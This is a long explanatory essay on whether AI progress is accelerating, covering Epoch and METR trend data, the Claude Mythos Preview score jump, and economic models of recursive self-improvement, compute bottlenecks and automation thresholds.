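A single index can mislead, so in April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI; a combined index of mathematics benchmarks; the time horizons measured by the non-profit evaluator METR; and an index of results on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. To make it harder to choose a favourable curve after the fact, they fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict scores over the next six months, then added the next result and repeated the exercise.

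Progress on three of the four measures had sped up. The best predictions for those three came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off step in September 2024 and a slope two to three times steeper after it. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the step is less certain than the acceleration.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch offers two possible reasons. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their recent training on working within those limits. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope could be hard to detect.

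The first reason would limit what we can learn from the other three results, which draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Such fields suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch cautions that AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. It also notes that reasoning models arrived at about the same time as heavier reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power per question, so the data cannot show which of these mattered most.

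### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known claim of a recent jump concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Most of the attention went to its hacking ability, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, focused on its general ability. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests, and the scores of its earlier models had followed a straight line. The post estimates from a graph of these scores that Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161.

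The figure of "over eight months" depends on where the trend bends. If it bends at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, which is 4.28 times as steep, so two months at the new pace equal 8.6 months at the old one. If it bends one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the new slope is only 1.86 times the old. A slope measured over two months depends heavily on its last point, so converting the score directly into months of progress is safer. Eight points at 15.7 points a year is about six months, which agrees with Todd's reading. Two months had passed, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of Anthropic's trend.

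The lead over the whole industry's trend was smaller. Todd cites outside estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's version of the index, and was told this was probably slightly too high. Epoch's trend line was at about 159.5 that day, so the model was at most five or six weeks ahead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later, and it scored 161.7.

Anthropic may just have been catching up. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.5 was almost four months behind the trend when it came out in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was nearly two months behind. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the industry for a while without advancing the frontier.

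Mythos Preview may also have been an unusually large model. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd suspected it was about five times larger. An increase like that brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later, and a company cannot repeat it every two months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that training took around 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. But that is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, so a training run of that size would be unusual only for Anthropic.

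Anthropic may also have tuned the model to its own tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while Epoch's gives more weight to advanced mathematics. If so, the gain could be real but narrower than the score suggests. Todd considered a lasting acceleration less plausible than a fluke, catching up or a larger model, but ruled nothing out.

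Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend, but this doesn't settle the question because the model seems to belong to a smaller class. Better evidence came in November, when METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI itself probably drove much of the speedup (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities more broadly have advanced at roughly twice the earlier pace, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

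The 1.9 is very close to the gentler of the two slopes from April and far below 4.28. Mythos Preview now looks like an early point on a steeper line, which may be steeper partly because Anthropic was catching up with the industry's leaders. Between Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose at about 23 points a year, while the industry's trend rose at 14. Anthropic had caught up by June, so further gains at that rate would have to steepen the industry's trend too. Epoch's data showed no sign of this by the end of August.

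### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an index. METR times paid experts on a set of tasks, has the model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. One task that takes human programmers about eight hours, according to Understanding AI, is speeding up a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips.

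METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It warns against reading the horizon as the time an AI spends working, since the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would, or as an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

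*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It reported that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter.

Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but it did not, and he saw no very large jumps. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending.

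METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not yet arrived. At this rate, a ten-year jump would require a horizon ten billion times longer than the trend predicted.

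Smaller jumps would be hard to detect because estimates of individual models' horizons are so uncertain. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The following month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from nearly five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. At the present rate, that rise would take almost five months, so Opus 4.6 seems to have come a little over two months early. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about 13 months of progress. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update includes much longer tasks, but the figures for how long they take humans are mostly estimates.

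The doubling time is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would shift all models by a similar factor and so barely change how fast they improve. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have used better experts for the harder tasks, and the effect of that bias remains untested.

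Tasks also do not get harder at an even rate as they get longer. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, based on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. Models passing through this easier range could explain some of the earlier acceleration, but not the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already beyond it.

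Companies can also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only a handful of tasks that take two to four hours, and that many of them came from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained heavily on such contests could lengthen its model's horizon without improving it much at other work.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But these tasks are too few to establish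 a trend.

One likely reason for the weakness is slow feedback. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and quick feedback on each. A program can check in seconds whether code runs, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

Results from ordinary work inside AI companies are uneven too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons on real work at 80% reliability. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

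Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, whereas a company's own employees already know the code. A job that takes an employee 20 minutes might take a newcomer two hours. But this probably does not explain a factor of 30 or 40, and METR itself has found that models do much worse on messier tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short record, but it does not support the idea of a jump.

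### Jump, change of slope or neither

No measure shows a ten-year jump, and none clearly shows even a one-year jump from a single release.

| Measure | Change of slope | Largest sudden step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's ECI | From 6 to 14 points a year | About nine months, in September 2024 | Change of slope, probably with a small step |
| Epoch's mathematics index | Two to three times steeper | Present in the best-fitting curve | Change of slope, probably with a small step |
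| METR's time horizon | Doubling time cut from seven months to 3.6 | Too uncertain to measure | Change of slope |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times steeper since October 2025 | About four months, for Mythos Preview | Change of slope, perhaps partly catching up |
| WeirdML V2 | None found | None found | Neither, though the early data are thin |
| METR's judgement tasks | Unknown | Unknown | Too few tasks to tell |

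The change in 2024 resembles what Grace noticed in older technologies, where a sudden advance often came with faster progress afterwards.

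## Modelling whether AI research can speed itself up

AI progress sped up after 2024, but this does not show whether it will keep accelerating. Companies can speed up research for a while by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI did the research, each improvement in AI would also add to the effort behind the next one. Economists have a fairly simple model of when this feedback loop speeds up and when it fades.

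### The growth equation

The model follows a quantity A, the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work of the same quality. The pace of improvement depends on A itself:

increase in A per month = k × A^r

The constant *k* sets the speed, and *r* is the returns exponent. If *r* is 1, *A* grows by the same percentage every month, so each doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, as the hyperbola for warships did in 1869. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

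The value of r comes from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

increase in A per month = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add to progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same team can achieve by 29%.

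A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower percentage gains. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have likewise needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

Full automation makes L depend on A. If C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, their number is C × A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

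increase in A per month = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

So r = 1 + λ − β. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each improvement then adds more than enough researchers to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses r for the ratio λ/β. Below, r always means the returns exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both have their threshold at 1, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the returns exponent is 1.2.

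An example with invented numbers shows how much small differences matter. Suppose AI has just taken over AI research and the first doubling of A takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger.

| λ − β | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |
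| 0 | 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 4 months | 14 months | 81 months |
| 0.2, but no doubling takes under two months | 1.2 at first, then 1 | 4 months | 2 months | 25 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so without the two-month minimum A would reach infinity after about 31 months. The minimum takes effect after the sixth doubling and adds only about two months to the first ten doublings. With the minimum, A never reaches infinity, and after 31 months it is about 7,000 times its starting value and doubling every two months.

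In the equation, A measures efficiency rather than intelligence, so Toby Ord suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation describes a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But the equation can also overestimate the speed-up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on the benchmark model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks), so running more copies does not help with a task that no existing model can do.

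### A minimum time for each trip round the loop

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so any gain in A immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help build its successor. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, where the curve becomes infinitely steep.

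He shows that if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, however short, growth can outrun any exponential but cannot become infinite in a finite time. Only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. For growth to become infinite, the trips would have to shorten towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many into a finite time. Trips of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on would not shorten quickly enough, because their total length grows without limit.

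Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example in 1985 where the times do shrink fast enough. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and they reach infinite speed after four years. The gain from each round never has to increase for this to happen.

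A minimum time per trip is a weaker limit than the minimum time per doubling in the table, because a single trip can produce several doublings. Suppose every trip takes two months, and successive trips multiply ability by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The time per doubling falls from two months to ten days, and after a year ability is about two million times its starting level. This growth is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

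Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for a loop, though some loops are much longer than others. It takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology and months to improve how companies train models. A model can take only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably soon stop producing improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

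He considers four phases plausible. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. The growth rate then rises as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop cannot get shorter, progress is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off as AI nears some limit, perhaps of its hardware, its training data or intelligence itself.

This could still produce a very fast transition, but probably not a jump of the kind AI Impacts counted. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, so ten doublings would take five years. In the example above, with the two-month minimum, they take 25 months. AI would then be almost three years ahead of the old trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off, and the lead would have built up gradually.

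Growth by generations could still look sudden from outside. In the example where each trip brings a larger gain, the sixth model is 64 times as capable as the fifth. If ability had previously doubled every six months, that single release would bring three years of progress. This would surprise someone who knew only the old trend, but not someone who had seen the earlier gains. Ord notes that even without an asymptote, AI that made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

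### Estimating the exponents

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but it is possible to estimate their ratio from two growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the benefit of adding researchers must exactly cancel the effect of ideas getting harder to find. This happens when λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of researchers

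If efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers every nine, the ratio is 1.5, meaning that each doubling of researchers has produced one and a half doublings of efficiency. After full automation, a doubling of efficiency would also double the number of researchers, and progress would accelerate.

Eth and Davidson gathered evidence on how fast AI software improves. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson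 settled on a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running models. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than that number, which would put the ratio above 1.

They conclude that full automation could plausibly set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes dramatically more capable within months on the same chips. But the ratio shows only which side of the threshold AI is on, not how quickly the doublings would shorten, which depends on λ − β. A ratio of 1.5 could mean λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, in which case ten doublings take 23 months, as in the table, or λ = 0.15 and β = 0.1, in which case they take about 34 months.

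Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used the same kind of model to estimate the speed. They varied three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from full automation, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its physical limits. Assuming AI can already do all AI research, they estimated a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of progress at the current rate into one year. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, whether or not AI research was fully automated. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records.

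### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of the research. They divide it into three links and multiply the strengths of those links. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of all research inputs, including computing power. Both are assumed to be about threefold a year, so the return is 1. The effect of efficiency on ability is estimated from the historical relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, assuming it has the same effect as doubling the computing power used for training. There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, which is how much one extra ECI point adds to research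 effort.

They therefore calculate how large this last link would need to be for a return of 1. The 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency would have to double research effort, so each point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

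Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. The estimate assumes that AI went from no measurable benefit to the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported, while the best Claude models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the benefit per point is rising, so the current figure could be above or below 9%.

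The 15% threshold is uncertain as well. It depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing, and published estimates disagree. Keeping the growth in research inputs at threefold a year, the threshold moves as follows:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
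| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The lower two growth rates cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and the higher two cover the whole process of building a model. At the highest growth rate, 9% would be enough. But that growth estimate dates from 2026, when research inputs may have been growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

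Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an indirect way to estimate the missing link. Older data imply that one ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the benefit of extra copies is proportional to the share of its research budget spent on running them, which no company has published. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if a point is worth 30% more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15% more.

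The futurist Ramez Naam is considerably more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His chart of the loop's strength credits the same model, but with a 9% gain per point, that model implies that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong. The gap is probably mainly due to how much AI is assumed to help research. The model gives Naam's range if AI made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. Naam's range is plausible, since technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

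Naam also reaches a different conclusion from Eth and Davidson because they estimate different things. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI can do all of the research, when doubling efficiency would double the whole research workforce. Naam and Cunningham use data from a period when a better model helps with only some of the work. A loop that is weak now could become much stronger near full automation. If a research project has ten equally long steps and AI can do nine of them almost instantly, the project goes at most ten times faster, because people still need the usual time for the tenth. Making the AI faster would then achieve almost nothing. That limit disappears once AI can also do the tenth step.

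The two approaches also attribute past progress differently. Eth and Davidson compare gains in efficiency with the number of human researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power every year. If the extra computing power produced much of the progress, the same number of researchers would have achieved less without it, and the true ratio is lower than it looks.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Ord expresses the strength of the feedback loop as a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. Above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations, and below 1 its effects fade. It may be hard to tell from outside when the number passes 1, because this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid even while the number is below 1. Passing 1 once would not guarantee an explosion, because the number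 can change as AI improves. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period are useful evidence but can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

### The loops through chips and money

Besides improving its own software, AI could design better chips, or help build and run the factories that make them. Forethought estimates the probability that each feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, based on judgement rather than measurement.

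Chip production may score highest because building more factories does not require new ideas, so β matters less. But the physical loops are slow, because a new chip design has to be manufactured and tested, and a factory takes years to build. Software, the loop that could produce the most abrupt transition, is therefore the least likely to keep going on its own.

The loops can also support one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could. For example, in the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, a software loop of strength 0.6 would fade by itself.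 If spending on chips for research added 0.3 and spending on training chips and data added 0.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

In Davidson and colleagues' simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The singularity is mathematical, meaning that a value becomes infinite at a definite date, so Ord's objection applies to the simulation's last stage. The simulation is more useful as evidence that modest automation outside software could make up for a software loop that is slightly too weak on its own. Six years would allow far more warning than the months that Eth and Davidson consider possible.

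### Whether experiments would hold everything up

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs scarce computing power as well as researchers, because developers test ideas by training models. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and the final training of models took up the other 10%.

How serious this bottleneck would be depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe it with a formula that combines researchers (L) and computing power for experiments (E):

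research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The constant ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is low if neither input can easily replace the other. Suppose L, E and output all start at 1, and a company then gets far more researchers but no more computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times as many researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
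|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |

The ½ weights are only illustrative, but they show that the severity of a bottleneck depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 the objection is close to decisive, while at 0.8 output still has a ceiling but research could become several times faster before reaching it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline version of the formula suggests that researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, but a second version, which takes into account that useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models, suggests that they cannot. The data are patchy, so these results are weak evidence for either side.

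Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many test models of a given quality on the same chips. In the formula, E then rises together with L, and output doubles whatever the elasticity is. They respond similarly to the objection that training each new model takes months, arguing that more efficient training could be shorter. But Ord's result applies once training times stop falling.

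Whether experiments come to need less computing power depends on how large they have to be. If a test on a small model reliably shows what will work on a large one, researchers can use each gain in efficiency to run more tests. If they have to test every idea at close to full size, and use their gains to build more capable models, each test takes as many chips as before.

Evidence from past progress favours the objection here. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, argue that efficiency in pretraining has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements therefore pay off mainly at large scale, so a test on a small model could miss them. Some may pay off only if the computing power for training keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

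ability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes ability ten times greater, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. With a fixed stock of chips, a software explosion would stop there.

They also offer another explanation of the same evidence. Companies have had more chips every year, so researchers have mainly had reason to look for methods that suit very large models. With a fixed supply of chips, AIs doing research might concentrate on methods that human researchers have neglected. Past data cannot show how many such methods exist.

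AI may also be much better at some parts of research than others, which would produce a spurt of progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the chips, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any chips, training would still need half as many as before. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that data could be another constraint. *Lossy self-improvement*, a blog essay, predicts that such friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight, though still fast enough to cause great social upheaval.

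The loop could accelerate without making AI much better at most other work, because it needs only the abilities that improve AI software. Many of these involve results that a computer can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might become extraordinarily good at making its own training cheaper while improving slowly at management or political strategy. The narrow gains could spread, for instance if an AI researcher discovered a method that let AI learn new jobs from a few examples, but the model does not guarantee that they would.

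Cunningham and Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), do not find the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies could at least help to settle the dispute over computing power. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest that companies start by asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a large number of AI researchers would soon be held back by a shortage of computing power.

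## Checking for jumps that need no self-improvement

AI could jump even if the self-improvement loop turns out to be weak. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace introduced a list of reasons to expect a jump around the arrival of AGI. She found none of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her. The list, on the AI Impacts website, includes replies to each argument and an assessment.

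| Argument for a jump | Main reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Humans evolved from other apes quickly but achieve vastly more | Evolution was not selecting for what humans are good at, and language may explain more than individual intelligence | Weak |
| Slightly larger brains bring much more ability, so extra chips might too | Developers would already be using huge numbers of chips | Weak |
| AI will improve itself | Feedback loops are common and rarely take over | The reply seems to succeed |
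| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
| Once one AGI exists, copies are cheap | The copies replace software that is only slightly worse | Rests on a confusion |
| Finding and training an AGI takes far more computing power than running it | The same reply applies | Weak, though a stronger version may exist |
| AGI may start high on a measure that had no earlier progress | If the measure mattered, a broader one would have recorded earlier progress | Unlikely |
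| AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, may have been a jump | One case would show little about AI in general | Not investigated |
| An AI good enough to replace a person will be far better at some skills | People and machines can share the work first | Countered, with possible exceptions |
| Steady technical progress may cross a threshold of usefulness | Developers will spend more to cross it, which uses up much of the gain | Weak |
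| Overtaking humans is such a threshold | Human skill varies, and so does the comparison from task to task | Weak |

Several of these replies depend on the fact that large jumps are rare. Grace argues that if cheap copying or uneven skills caused jumps, history would be full of them. This is reasonable, but the replies could fail together if AI differs from earlier technologies in some important way. The list also dates from 2018, and there is more recent evidence on some of its points.

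### The last slow step

Computer engineers have a formula, called Amdahl's law, for how much the steps that people still do hold back a partly automated project:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the automated share of the work, measured by how long people used to spend on it, and *s* is how many times faster that share now runs. For a project that used to take 100 days, it gives:

| Share automated | Days needed if s = 100 | Speed-up if s = 100 | Speed-up if s = 1,000 |
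|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2 | 50 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 1 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Making the AI ten times faster saves less than a day when 90% of the project is automated, but makes the whole project ten times faster when all of it is. AI could therefore get faster for years with little effect, until full automation makes its speed matter suddenly. Aircraft speed similarly began to matter for crossing the Atlantic once an aeroplane had the range to do it.

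If automation went straight from 90% to 100% with *s* at 100, the project would become eleven times faster. In a field where project speed had been doubling every year, this would be about three and a half years of progress in one step. That is a big shock, but well short of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off.

The formula assumes that the steps never change and that nobody can speed up the human ones. But people whose work AI has taken over can help with what is left. If ten people had each done a tenth of the project in turn, and all ten now worked on the last tenth together, they might finish it in one day instead of ten. The project would then take about two days, so most of the gain would arrive before full automation. The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. And it doesn't show how long the last few percent will take to automate, which could be years if those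 are the hardest parts.

Grace considers a similar mechanism in self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to replace drivers, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they become common. She replies that new technology usually helps people before it replaces them, as computers already help drivers navigate. But she grants that this does not work for every skill, since a human driver cannot use the speed of a computer that is fast but cannot drive safely. Her reply is weakest for the last slow step, because that step is a problem of speed.

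A company could see this kind of jump coming by recording how much of each project's time is spent waiting for a person. If AI is already very fast and that share is nearing zero, a small further improvement could have a large effect.

### Work that nobody needs to check

Suppose a report takes an employee an hour to write, and an AI's version takes 40 minutes to check. If the employee has to rewrite every faulty report from scratch, an AI that is right 80% of the time saves eight minutes per report, and one that is right 95% of the time saves 17. Even a perfect AI would save only 20 minutes if the employee kept checking.

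The employer should stop the checks once they cost more than the errors they prevent. If each uncaught error costs as much as 20 hours of the employee's work, that point comes when the AI is right about 96.5% of the time. The employee's time per report then falls from 42 minutes to nothing, even though the AI has improved only slightly.

But the employer gains almost nothing at the switch, because uncaught errors now add an average of 42 minutes of work per report. The amount of work AI does unsupervised jumps, while the savings come later, as the AI makes fewer errors. Grace's reply about thresholds of usefulness is similar. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets reached 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because buyers would pay much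 more for the extra speed. She presents this as a theoretical argument and is unsure how well the evidence supports it.

The threshold also varies between jobs. If an uncaught error wastes five hours of work, the employer in the example should stop checking once the AI is right 83% of the time. If it wastes 200 hours, the threshold is 99.7%. Across an economy, these switches would probably be spread over years. They could still cluster, because many firms use the same few models, and one release could take many jobs past their thresholds in the same month.

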